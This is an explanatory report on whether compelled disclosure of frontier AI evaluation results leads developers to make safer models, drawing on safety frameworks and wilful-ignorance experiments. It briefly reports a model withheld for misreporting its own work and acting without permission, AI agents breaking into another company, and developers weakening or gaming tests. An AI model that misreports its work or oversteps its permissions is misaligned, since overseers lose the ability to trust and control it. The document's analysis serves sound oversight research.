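# Does mandatory disclosure of AI evaluation results change what developers do?

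## What disclosure to staff means and how it could change a model

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. At first, developers could keep the results to themselves. That has partly changed. California and the European Union now require large developers to report on their tests, some developers have promised to show results to their own employees, and outside organisations have begun to place people inside the companies. Disclosure is compelled when a law, a contract or a binding policy makes the developer pass on test results to named people.

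Disclosure to staff is narrower than publication: it means sharing a model's evaluation results with the developer's employees, most of whom had no part in the test. The hope is that a company will act on a danger if many of its employees know about it. But people tend to avoid learning things that would make their work awkward, and a company with legal concerns and a launch date may do so even more.

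### The tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the idea, and it lists abilities to look for, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deceiving people and copying itself to other computers. It separates what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, which alignment evaluations test (alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its makers intend). A model that can write attack code but refuses to do so still has the capability. A user may find a way round the refusal, or a thief may copy the model and train the refusal out of it.

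Testers often need better prompts, extra tools or additional training to bring out a model's abilities, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that nobody tried very hard to find it. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of testing as "nascent" and notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after release.

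Developers turn scores into decisions through published safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they do about them. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels at which the developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Safeguards are measures to stop a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting access. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model with a "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a "Critical" capability, which could open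 new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

It is often unclear whether a model has reached such a threshold. OpenAI's routine tests can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold, so the company also considers trials by human experts and other evidence. The final decision is a judgement, usually made as a launch approaches.

### From a result to a changed model

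The people who run the tests mostly do not decide on release, so a worrying result has to reach those who do. At Anthropic, subject experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which it said in August 2026 it was rewriting, the leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

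Suppose a company is nine days from launching a new model. A biologist on its testing team gives twenty volunteers without laboratory training a harmless planning exercise that stands in for part of making a pathogen. Two of the ten volunteers with a search engine finish, compared with seven of the ten with the new model. The biologist sends a three-page report to the head of safety, who forwards it to the chief executive with advice to wait. The report also goes to two hundred other employees, and one of them, an engineer, asks at the weekly meeting whether the launch is still on. The chief executive postpones it by a month. The company retrains the model, adds a filter and repeats the exercise with people who are trying hard to beat the filter, and this time two of ten finish.

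That story has five steps, and they serve to compare very different cases:

1. **Test.** Somebody runs an evaluation that could reveal the danger.
2. **Record.** Somebody writes the result down where others can find and understand it.
3. **Tell.** The result reaches people outside the testing team.
4. **Decide.** Someone with authority over the model chooses what to do about it.
5. **Revise.** The company changes the model, its safeguards or its release.

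The release may be internal rather than public. Developers often use a model inside the company first (internal deployment), where it can do damage if it has access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate stages for research, internal use and outside use, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

A safer revision is a risk-reducing change that a developer makes because of a test result. It can be retraining, added safeguards, restricted release, delay or cancellation. It is hard for outsiders to check whether the result prompted the change and whether the change reduced risk. A better score on a second test may mean only that the developer trained the model on the test. Shevlane and colleagues compare a deliberate version of this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars limited their emissions only under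 test conditions.

It is also hard to tell whether a developer revised a model because of an evaluation result. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. But its AI agents had also just broken into another company, Hugging Face, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the pause each of these explains. The changes included new monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

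A clearer example came in late September, when OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model failed on alignment, not dangerous capabilities. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to continue without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Researchers raised the problem in internal testing and managers acted on it, so all five steps worked. Still, a model that misreports its work is also a bad product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as an ordinary one about what would be good for users. Managers may be slower to act on a danger to people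 who don't use the product.

### Four audiences

An employee who learns that the model helped seven novices out of ten may act out of conscience or professional pride, since few engineers want to have built a model that went wrong. Employees can also object early, to someone who can still change the plan. If only the tester and the tester's manager know the result, the manager can let the matter drop, but a quiet launch is harder when two hundred people know and each knows that the others do. Anthropic's policy commits it to share final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones with all regular-clearance staff, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Employees also have reasons not to object, since they often own shares and work towards the same launch date. Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model,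 so the final version may reach most readers too late to affect a particular release.

A company's board can overrule or replace its chief executive, and directors who have seen a warning cannot easily claim later that they didn't know. How much a warning changes depends on when directors see it. Anthropic's executives normally decide first, then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism of the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger its competitors already pose.

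A regulator can demand answers and seek penalties, and what a developer tells one may later serve as evidence. A developer's legal exposure is not limited to its formal reports. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit like that could lead a company's lawyer to advise fixing problems sooner or recording fewer of them.

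Disclosure to **the public** puts pressure on a developer's reputation through customers, journalists and possible recruits. Developers usually disclose results in a system card, a document published with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Publication carries risks that disclosure to the other audiences mostly avoids. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a result can show hostile groups which weapons are now feasible, and that rivals who learn they are behind may cut their own safety work to catch up. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that point to weak safeguards, even though outsiders would most like to see those tests.

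Embedded evaluators are an attempt to get round this. They belong to an outside organisation but work inside a developer, with access like that of staff, to assess it. What they may publish has to be negotiated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the visit become public. Such a clause could make more developers willing to host evaluators, but it could also leave outsiders knowing little more than that an assessment took place.

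### Ways of not knowing

Information avoidance means not obtaining information that is easy to get. It can be innocent, as when someone skips the end of a film review to avoid spoilers. Wilful ignorance is information avoidance that lets a person do something they would find harder to justify if they knew its effects. Courts have dealt with it for well over a century, typically in cases where a courier deliberately didn't ask what was in a package. English and American judges have often treated such deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge.

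A company can keep a dangerous capability out of its test results at any of the five steps. The simplest way is not to test. A subtler way is to test weakly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several methods for this, including making little effort to draw out the capability and giving outside testers only a weaker version of the model or one trained to refuse. It also lists removing the dangerous ability before the test, which would be an improvement if the company then released that version. The paper therefore raises the question of how a developer could prove that the model it tested is the model it released.

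Developers often have a legal motive for not recording dangerous results. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that lawyers commonly advise against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent in court can obtain the documents. Where no law requires records, a firm that keeps candid ones takes on a legal risk that less candid rivals avoid. Even a recorded result may never leave the testing team, or may go to people who never open it. A disclosure duty that only counts recipients is satisfied even if none of them read the result.

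Sometimes everyone on staff reads the result and the developer still launches the model unchanged. From outside, this can look the same as a launch where staff didn't know the result.

### Oversight and accepted risk

Many gaps in testing are honest mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. A company that preferred a low score would test the same way. But the testers disclosed the limitation in an internal report, and the company said it had begun to track such gaps, which is evidence against that explanation. The company also judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk, though that judgement was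 in its own favour. A gap is wilful ignorance rather than oversight if somebody had reason to look, could have looked easily and preferred not to. Outsiders can seldom tell what somebody preferred, but they can see whether the company went back and looked once someone had pointed out the gap.

An informed decision to accept a risk differs from both, because the people who decide have the result in front of them. OpenAI's governance framework provides for a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's policy requires an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that this lets Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed. Even if such a decision seems reckless, disclosure has worked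 through the fourth step, but the fifth does not follow. Knowledge alone may therefore fail to produce safer models even when nothing is concealed.

### Two expectations

The argument for mandatory disclosure is that people act better when they are informed. A manager whose colleagues have also read the biologist's three pages has to give them a reason for launching, and some reasons are embarrassing to say aloud. Casper and colleagues expect a similar effect from requiring firms to document their risks, because a firm that knows others may read about those risks has reason to be diligent about them.

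A duty to disclose could instead discourage companies from looking for problems. If the law attaches consequences to a bad result but none to having no result, the easiest way to comply is to have fewer results. A developer could choose easier tests or run them late, and everything it disclosed would still be true.

These two can both be right because they concern different steps. Disclosure might improve a company's decisions about the dangers it has found but also lead it to find fewer. Much depends on what the duty covers. If it covers only existing results, the developer can still choose whether to look for dangers. If it also requires testing and record-keeping, and someone competent judges the tests, the developer loses the easier ways to avoid the duty, but the process costs more and is more intrusive.

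Nobody appears to have directly measured whether mandatory disclosure leads developers to build safer models. A proper study would compare similar developers with and without a duty to disclose, and count the changes each made because of its tests. This would be difficult because there are only a handful of developers, the same laws reach most of them at about the same time, and many changes are made to models the public never sees.

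The existing evidence covers only parts of the question. Laboratory experiments, in which about 40% of participants choose not to learn how their decision affects someone else, isolate cause and effect well, but the stakes are small and there is no launch date. Experiments with engineers and managers involve people more like the staff concerned. An economic model of a firm that chooses whether to test can show when the firm benefits from not testing, but not how often firms avoid it. Disclosure laws for mines, drug trials and workplace chemicals impose real duties and penalties, but in other industries. Published bias tests of commercial AI systems show how AI companies respond to public embarrassment, but over a different kind of harm. The events inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's first year of enforcement, involve the relevant companies and dangers, but there is no comparison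 group, and the accounts often come from the companies themselves.

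## Experiments in which people can choose not to know

Economists and psychologists study wilful ignorance with a small game about money. One player, the chooser, picks one of two ways to pay themselves and a stranger, and can decide not to find out what the stranger will get. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the version that most later studies copy. The game covers only the later of the five steps, because an accurate result already exists and the chooser decides only whether to look at it and what to do. That makes it a clean test of whether being told changes a decision, though only a decision about a few dollars.

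### The hidden-payoff game

Option A always pays the chooser $6 and option B always pays $5. What the stranger gets depends on which of two versions of the game the pair is playing:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | chooser $6, stranger $1 | chooser $5, stranger $5 |
| Interests align | chooser $6, stranger $5 | chooser $5, stranger $1 |

In the conflicting version, the chooser can give up one dollar to get the stranger four more. In the aligned version, option A is better for both people.

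Some choosers played the conflicting version with every payoff on the screen, and 74% of them picked B, the fair option. Others saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the two versions were equally likely, and they could click a button for free to see which one they were playing. In this group, 44% did not click. Of those in the group who were playing the conflicting version, only 37% picked B.

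Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same main title, break these figures down. Of the choosers who clicked and found a conflict, 75% were fair, almost the same share as among those who saw everything from the start. Of those who didn't click, none were. So the fall in fairness came from the people who hadn't looked. (The groups were small. Choosers who hadn't clicked all picked A in the conflicting version, but only two-thirds did in the aligned one, although they couldn't know which they were playing. That gap must be chance.)

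The result is odd because checking is free and most people in this game would rather be fair than take the extra dollar. Larson and Capra suspected that some people didn't check because a click takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because people tend to judge a harmful omission more kindly than a harmful act. They reran the game on paper with 54 students, half of them choosers. Choosers who weren't shown the stranger's payoffs at the start had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the payoffs, so looking and not looking took the same effort and time. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. When the payoffs were visible from the start, 78% of choosers were fair, compared with 22% when they had to pick a folder. Of those who had to pick, 53% opened the folder that didn't reveal the payoffs. The sample is too small for the percentages to be precise,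 but effort and delay can't explain the effect.

### What being told changes

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of the experiments that followed. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, in 56 comparisons between a group that had the information and a group that could avoid it. When participants could avoid the information, 40% did on average, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when the experimenters provided it. An early abstract of the project, *Willful Ignorance*, reported 38% avoidance based on 34 papers. Results from unpublished papers didn't differ significantly from those in published ones, which is some evidence that journals had not selected only the striking results.

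Linh Vu gives the underlying shares in a summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. 55% of people were fair when the experimenters told them the consequences, and 39% were fair when they were free not to look. Those who chose to look were 7 points more likely to be fair than those who were told, so about 62%. These averages are enough to reconstruct what happens to 100 choosers whose interests conflict with the stranger's:

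| | Fair | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 are told | 55 | 45 |
| Free not to look: the 60 who look | 37 | 23 |
| Free not to look: the 40 who don't | 2 | 38 |
| Free not to look: all 100 | 39 | 61 |

If somebody makes the 40 look and the other 60 behave as before, the 60 make 37 of the 55 fair choices and the 40 make the remaining 18. So about 18 of the 40 are fair when they know, compared with 2 when they don't. The other 22 still take the extra dollar, as do the 23 selfish people who chose to look.

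On these averages, compelled disclosure cuts selfish choices from 61 to 45 in every 100, or by about a quarter. The remaining 45 people choose selfishly even though they know the consequences. The original experiment is far more encouraging, because making everyone look would have cut selfish choices by more than half, from 63% to 26%. The averages deserve more weight because they come from thousands of people rather than one small sample.

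For an AI developer, a quarter is closer to a best case than a forecast. The calculation assumes that everyone who receives a test result reads and understands it, that nobody weakened the test beforehand, and that the reader has the power to act. If only half of the people who would rather not know read the report, the 16 changed decisions become 8. But a quarter is an upper limit only on the effect of knowing the result. A developer's employees also know that their colleagues know, which adds pressure that the game was designed to exclude.

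The reconstruction also assumes that people who avoid information respond to it normally when they get it anyway, rather than resenting it and refusing to change their choice. Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Unwillingly Informed*, tested this by adding a third player, the informer, who could overrule a chooser's decision not to look. The chooser then saw the true payoffs and could change their choice. Almost half of the choosers tried to avoid the information and got it from the informer regardless. Most of them then revised their choice in the stranger's favour, at a cost to themselves. That is slightly better than the 18 in 40 from the averages, and it is probably the most hopeful result for mandatory disclosure in this literature.

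Two other findings from the same experiment are less hopeful. Choosers who knew that an informer might overrule them were no more likely to look for themselves, though an earlier study by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls had found that the prospect of being informed did make people more likely to look. Choosers could also give the informer a small bonus at the experimenters' expense. Most did, but those who had received bad news against their will were more likely to withhold the bonus. An employee who insists on circulating a bad test result might face a similar reaction.

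### Excuses, indifference and inattention

People who don't look may want an excuse to take the money, may intend to take it whatever the answer is, or may not be paying attention. The reason matters for disclosure, because a clear memo is enough for an inattentive manager, but a manager who wants an excuse will look for another one after reading it.

Vu and colleagues argue against pure inattention by comparing people who chose to see the information with people who were given it. If people skipped the button at random, both groups would choose fairly about as often. Those who clicked chose fairly 7 percentage points more often, so people who cared about the stranger were more likely to look. Indifference doesn't fully explain the avoidance either. If only people who would have been selfish anyway had avoided the information, the share of fair choices would not have dropped by 16 points.

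This is a good argument against each explanation alone, but it doesn't rule out the two together. In the example, 18 of the 55 people who would be fair if told don't look (33%), and 22 of the 45 who would be selfish if told don't look (49%). The same numbers could arise without anyone making excuses, if a third of everybody isn't paying attention and a few more of the selfish people don't look because the answer wouldn't change their choice.

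tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, make a related objection. A chooser who doesn't look knows only that A pays them more, so A is the obvious pick whatever their reason for not looking. The selfish choice that follows is therefore no evidence of a selfish motive.

To study people's motives for avoiding information, one experiment had 878 online participants make a series of decisions over about ten days. In some decisions they saw all the payoffs, and in others they could avoid part of the information. In one setting, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities and chose between a fairer split and a larger total. Their own money wasn't at stake there, so they had no selfishness to excuse. A third setting also used two charities,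 but one option was better for everyone, so participants had no painful trade-off to avoid either.

23% of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, 20% when they had to choose between charities, and 13% when there was no trade-off. The option not to know also shifted choices by about 12 points, whether or not the participant's own money was involved. So a good deal of what looks like moral evasion also happens when people have no selfish reason to avoid the information.

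Pesch and colleagues observed the same people in every setting, so they could group them by when they ignored information. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when personal money was at stake, 33% came from people who ignored information in every setting, which suggests inattention. People who ignored it only when there was a trade-off made 19%, and people who ignored it only when they stood to gain made 41%. About half of the people in this last group were generous when the payoffs were visible but selfish when they could avoid looking, which is the pattern expected from excuse-making. These people made 21% of all the decisions to stay ignorant in that setting.

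The 21% figure is probably too low, because most of the rest of that last group were selfish both times, and some of them may have avoided the information to spare themselves guilt. Motives inferred from patterns are also only approximate, and the less generous participants were more likely to drop out before the end. Still, it seems safer to say that between a fifth and two-fifths of the ignorance in these experiments is strategic than to treat the whole 40% as wilful in the strict sense.

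### Protecting a self-image

People in these experiments choose anonymously, so deliberate ignorance can only serve as an excuse to themselves, and they know that they chose not to look. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain how the excuse can still work with a model that they later published as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017). They treat a person as two selves, one who acts and one who observes the actions and infers from them what sort of person this is. The acting self wants the observing self to think well of it.

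In the model, a person's satisfaction is

$$u = a(\theta W - c) - kI + \mu E[\theta \mid \sigma, a]$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the person does the generous thing and 0 if not, $c$ is what it costs them, and $W$ is the good it does, which may be zero. $\theta$ is how much they really care about others. $I$ is 1 if they get the information, and $k$ is its price. The last term is self-image, where $E[\theta \mid \sigma, a]$ is how caring the watching self judges them to be, given what they learned ($\sigma$) and did, and $\mu$ is how much that judgment matters to them.

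If the generous act is likely enough to do good, the model has an equilibrium in which people who care enough look, and are generous when it helps, while the rest don't look and keep the money. Not looking lowers people's opinion of themselves, but much less than knowingly harming somebody would, because plenty of moderately decent people don't look, whereas only a thoroughly selfish person would knowingly do harm. Some of those who almost care enough to look would have been generous if they had found out it would help, and can truthfully tell themselves so. They avoid finding out because they would then feel obliged to pay.

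Some invented numbers show how this works in the hidden-payoff game. Suppose a chooser's self-image is worth $1.20 to them if they know they behaved well, 80 cents if they didn't look, and nothing if they knowingly took money at the stranger's expense. If the experimenter shows them that their interests conflict with the stranger's, being fair is worth $1.20 minus the dollar it costs, or 20 cents, so they are fair. If they can choose whether to look, looking gives them an even chance of that 20 cents and of $1.20 (when interests align, they can take the $6 with a clear conscience), which averages 70 cents. Not looking is worth 80 cents, so the same person doesn't look and takes the $6.

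The model predicts that people will be more willing to look after they have made their choice, because ignorance can no longer spare them from having to be generous. An explanation based on inattention doesn't predict this. Grossman and van der Weele gave some choosers the chance to see the stranger's payoffs before choosing and others only afterwards, when it was too late to affect their decision. More people looked when the chance came afterwards. A company that runs its most revealing tests after launch would fit the same pattern, although it could have other reasons.

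The results of tho Pesch and colleagues also give the theory some support. People who were generous when informed but selfish when they could avoid the information scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on a standard measure of concern for others. They are the people the model describes, and the ones whose behavior compelled disclosure could change. It would have little effect on people who would look anyway or who don't care about the answer.

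### Blame, price and defaults

Ignorance may protect people from the judgment of others as well as from damage to their self-image. Grossman and Hua's review, *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (2025), cites an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which not knowing still shielded choosers from some of the blame for a bad outcome. Judges who treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge are therefore stricter than the ordinary people in these experiments. As long as the public is more forgiving of a company that didn't know than of one that did, the company has a reason not to know, even if nobody inside it feels guilty.

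One way to reduce avoidance is to charge people for staying ignorant. In a second experiment, Grossman and van der Weele varied the price of seeing the stranger's payoffs. More people stayed ignorant as the price rose, and some were willing to pay to stay ignorant, which laziness doesn't easily explain. Grossman and Hua's review finds the same pattern more widely. People avoid information less when it is cheaper or when acting fairly costs them less, but some still avoid it even when they have to pay to do so. A modest fine for failing to test would therefore probably reduce avoidance without ending it, and those who still didn't test would tend to be the ones with the most to lose from knowing the results.

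The way the choice is presented seems to matter at least as much as the price. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) varied only what happened if the chooser did nothing. When choosers had to click to get the information, 45% stayed ignorant, compared with 25% when they had to click either way and only 3% when they had to click to avoid it. If this carries over to companies, showing people a test result would do far more than making it available on request, although both could count as disclosure. The 25% figure is less certain, since Larson and Capra also forced an active choice and found 53% ignorant, but no comparable result contradicts the 3%.

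Grossman, Hua and colleagues found that the share of choosers who avoided the information fell by more than half when the decision whether to look and the decision how to divide the money appeared on separate screens rather than together. But in Grossman's earlier work the two layouts had given nearly identical results, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

### How well the result holds up

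The basic finding is robust, but its size is not. Grossman and Hua looked at 14 studies that used the hidden-payoff game and found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%, the same share as in the original experiment. The effect on fairness varies at least as much:

| Study | Fair when payoffs are visible | Fair when free not to look | Did not look |
|---|---|---|---|
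| Dana and colleagues | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Vu and colleagues (average) | 55% | 39% | 40% |
| tho Pesch and colleagues | 77% | about 65% | 23% |

Newer studies mostly agree with the older ones. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) found in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* that about two-thirds of American partisans avoided the information. Selfish choices rose by around 21 points when participants knew nothing about the other person's politics and by around 32 when the other person supported their own party, so people weren't using ignorance only against opponents. A 2025 experiment with nearly 8,000 people in 20 countries also let some participants avoid learning the consequences of their choices. According to AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial*, guilt was the strongest motive for fairness in every country.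 Molho (2025), who led the work, notes that the strength of guilt varied between countries for reasons not yet understood.

Not every experiment finds the effect. The registry entry for the informer experiment, *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022), records that the team's first attempt to reproduce the basic effect, with 116 pairs, failed and a second succeeded. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norwegian samples, donation settings and games that involve trust, and report that small changes in wording can have outsized effects. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* describes a bribery experiment that found no such effect. One possible reason is that people who don't think taking a bribe breaks a strong norm need no excuse. By the same logic, staff who see nothing wrong in launching a risky model have little reason to avoid its test results or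 to change course when they read them.

### From a dollar to a product launch

This game is very different from a decision about an AI model, most obviously in its stakes. A chooser gives up one dollar to give a stranger four, while a developer that postpones a launch may lose a great deal of money and its lead over a rival. People avoid information less when being fair costs little, so they presumably avoid it more when being fair costs a lot, and more of them will also be selfish with full knowledge. But the harm is greater too, and many people who would keep a dollar at a stranger's expense would not knowingly help someone make a pathogen. The experiments can't show which of these effects is stronger.

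The likelihood of harm is another difference, and theory and evidence disagree slightly about its effect. In Grossman and van der Weele's model, ignorance is most attractive when bad news is likely, but Grossman and Hua report that people also avoid information more readily when their selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone, because ignorance then weighs less on their conscience. Dangerous-capability evaluations often concern harms that are improbable but enormous, and none of these games has tested that combination.

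The participants are also anonymous, while people in a company are known to their colleagues and have careers to consider. In the 20-country experiment, guilt affected people's decisions more than shame did, even though some participants knew that their decision would become public. This suggests that private knowledge matters more than exposure, but it is weak evidence about disclosure to staff, because the participants were strangers in an online study rather than colleagues who meet every week.

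In the game, one person learns the facts, makes the decision and pays for it, whereas in a company different people do these things and the money mostly belongs to somebody else. Experiments on groups partly address this difference. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* reports an experiment in which participants made climate-related choices either individually or by vote. In every arrangement they chose selfishly less often when they could see the harm to others from the start, but the size of the difference depended on how the group decided. Later experiments have put similar choices to people who build AI. Studying the motives of firms themselves requires a different kind of model.

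Participants also play most of these games only once, while a developer faces the same choice with every new model. In the study by tho Pesch and colleagues, participants avoided information less often in the later rounds, so repetition might make developers less likely to avoid it too. But a developer that has learned how awkward a test result can be could just as easily learn to avoid finding out.

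The last difference may matter most for disclosure. The information in the game is a single number that is certainly true, and choosers can't pick an easier test. The result of a capability evaluation is uncertain, and people with a reason to avoid bad news may help produce it. Dana and colleagues also ran treatments in which choosers could obscure the link between their choice and its outcome in other ways, for instance by leaving the recipient unsure whether the choice had caused the outcome. Choices were less fair in those treatments too, so making people read a report removes only one of the available excuses.

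## Experiments with AI engineers, managers and AI agents

Researchers have interviewed thousands of people who build AI systems but have rarely experimented on them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of work to make AI fair, transparent, private and safe, and only two used controlled experiments. Two experiments from 2020, both by Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School and co-authors, resemble a developer's workplace more closely than the hidden-payoff game does. They deal with unfair predictions rather than dangerous capabilities, but the participants are engineers and managers who learn that a product has a fault.

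### Engineers with skewed data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each of about 400 AI engineers to write an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of information found on a job application, and then run it on 20,000 new people. About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Nearly a third of the bootcamp participants had already worked as software engineers at well-known companies. The researchers compared the algorithms' 8.2 million predictions with real scores from an international test of adult skills.

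The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | skewed | none | biased predictions |
| Better data | representative | none | less bias |
| Reminder | skewed | a note that algorithms can be biased | more accurate, but mostly not because of less bias |
| Guidance | skewed | the same note and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed data | worse than the reminder group |

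The skewed data, which over-represented people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths, caused most of the bias in the predictions. Within each group, the researchers also varied the incentives, which for students were the accuracy needed to pass and the extra credit on offer. Engineers with better data worked longer hours and responded more to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. Engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote algorithms that were just as biased as everyone else's.

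The reminder is the closest thing in the experiment to telling staff about a test result. Engineers who got it mostly reduced the variance of their algorithms' predictions and left the bias unchanged. If a group of women would really score 100 on average, and an algorithm's predictions for them range from 70 to 110 and average 90, the ten-point shortfall is bias and the scatter around 90 is variance. The engineers seem to have worked more carefully in general without fixing the problem they had been warned about. In their later paper on managers, Cowgill and his co-authors call reminders one of the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness, which is more than this result supports.

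The engineers who understood the guidance reduced bias, though they may just have been better engineers. Most engineers didn't follow it. The guidance group got the same reminder as the reminder group, so those who didn't follow the guidance should have done equally well if they had simply ignored the paper. They did worse, so the paper probably made their work worse, perhaps because they spent time on an unfamiliar method or got a correction only half right. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial, they warned that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly.

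The engineers were not wilfully ignoring the bias. The researchers scored every algorithm on a representative sample, so an engineer who corrected the skew would have earned a better grade or a bigger bonus. Most engineers still didn't remove the bias, even though they had been warned about it and controlled their own code. An engineer at an AI company who reads that seven out of ten novices finished the planning exercise with the model's help may also want to fix the problem but not know how. Disclosure to staff would do more if the report went to people who can fix the fault and included enough detail for them to start.

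Honest engineers may also miss dangers because they check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation a coding task in which a simple mistake led, at random, to either an expected or an unexpected result. The candidates were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. If evaluators expect a new model to be safe, they will probably take longer to notice a bug that hides a dangerous ability than one that falsely indicates it, even if they all want to know the truth.

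### Managers and figures behind a click

For the second experiment, reported in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) ran two online surveys, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants read two business cases and said whether the company in each should adopt an algorithm. One algorithm screened job applicants for a technology company, and 71% of the people it recommended for technical roles were men. The other set interest rates for small-business loans and charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly more than white borrowers.

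The existing process, in which people made these decisions, was worse on both counts. A random third of participants were shown the figures for it, a third could click to see them, and a third were told nothing about them. In the first survey, participants who were shown the figures recommended the algorithm more strongly, by 0.65 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average manager past three-quarters of those who hadn't seen them. For participants who clicked, the difference was 0.63. The second survey gave similar results (0.55 and 0.57).

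The tables in the study's *Online Appendix* show how managers who clicked to see the hidden figures responded, but not how many clicked, so the experiment can't give an avoidance rate to compare with the 40% from the hidden-payoff games. It was also a weak test of avoidance, because the hidden figures favored the algorithm and a manager who wanted to adopt it had no reason to avoid them. The experiment does show that managers change their recommendations when they can compare a bad number with the alternative, whether they are shown the comparison or look it up.

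Disclosure rules that cover only an AI system's bad results can mislead people because they leave out how the alternative performs. Managers who saw only an algorithm's faults were more inclined to keep a process that treated women and minorities worse than the algorithm did. Similarly, knowing that seven in ten novices finished an exercise with a model's help means little without knowing that two in ten finished it with a search engine.

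Between the two cases in the first survey, the researchers gave some participants an opinion article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, and others one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people. The first article lowered recommendations by 0.28 standard deviations and the second raised them by 0.19. Readers of the pessimistic article expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, and in some analyses they also seemed less interested in the figures for the existing process. The difference between the two articles' effects is statistically clear, but several of the separate effects could be due to chance.

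Cowgill and colleagues point out that human judgement is harder to audit than an algorithm. A manager who drops the algorithm for fear of a lawsuit may therefore reduce the company's legal risk without helping applicants. This resembles the lawyer's advice not to put dangers in writing, since in both cases the company chooses the option that leaves less evidence.

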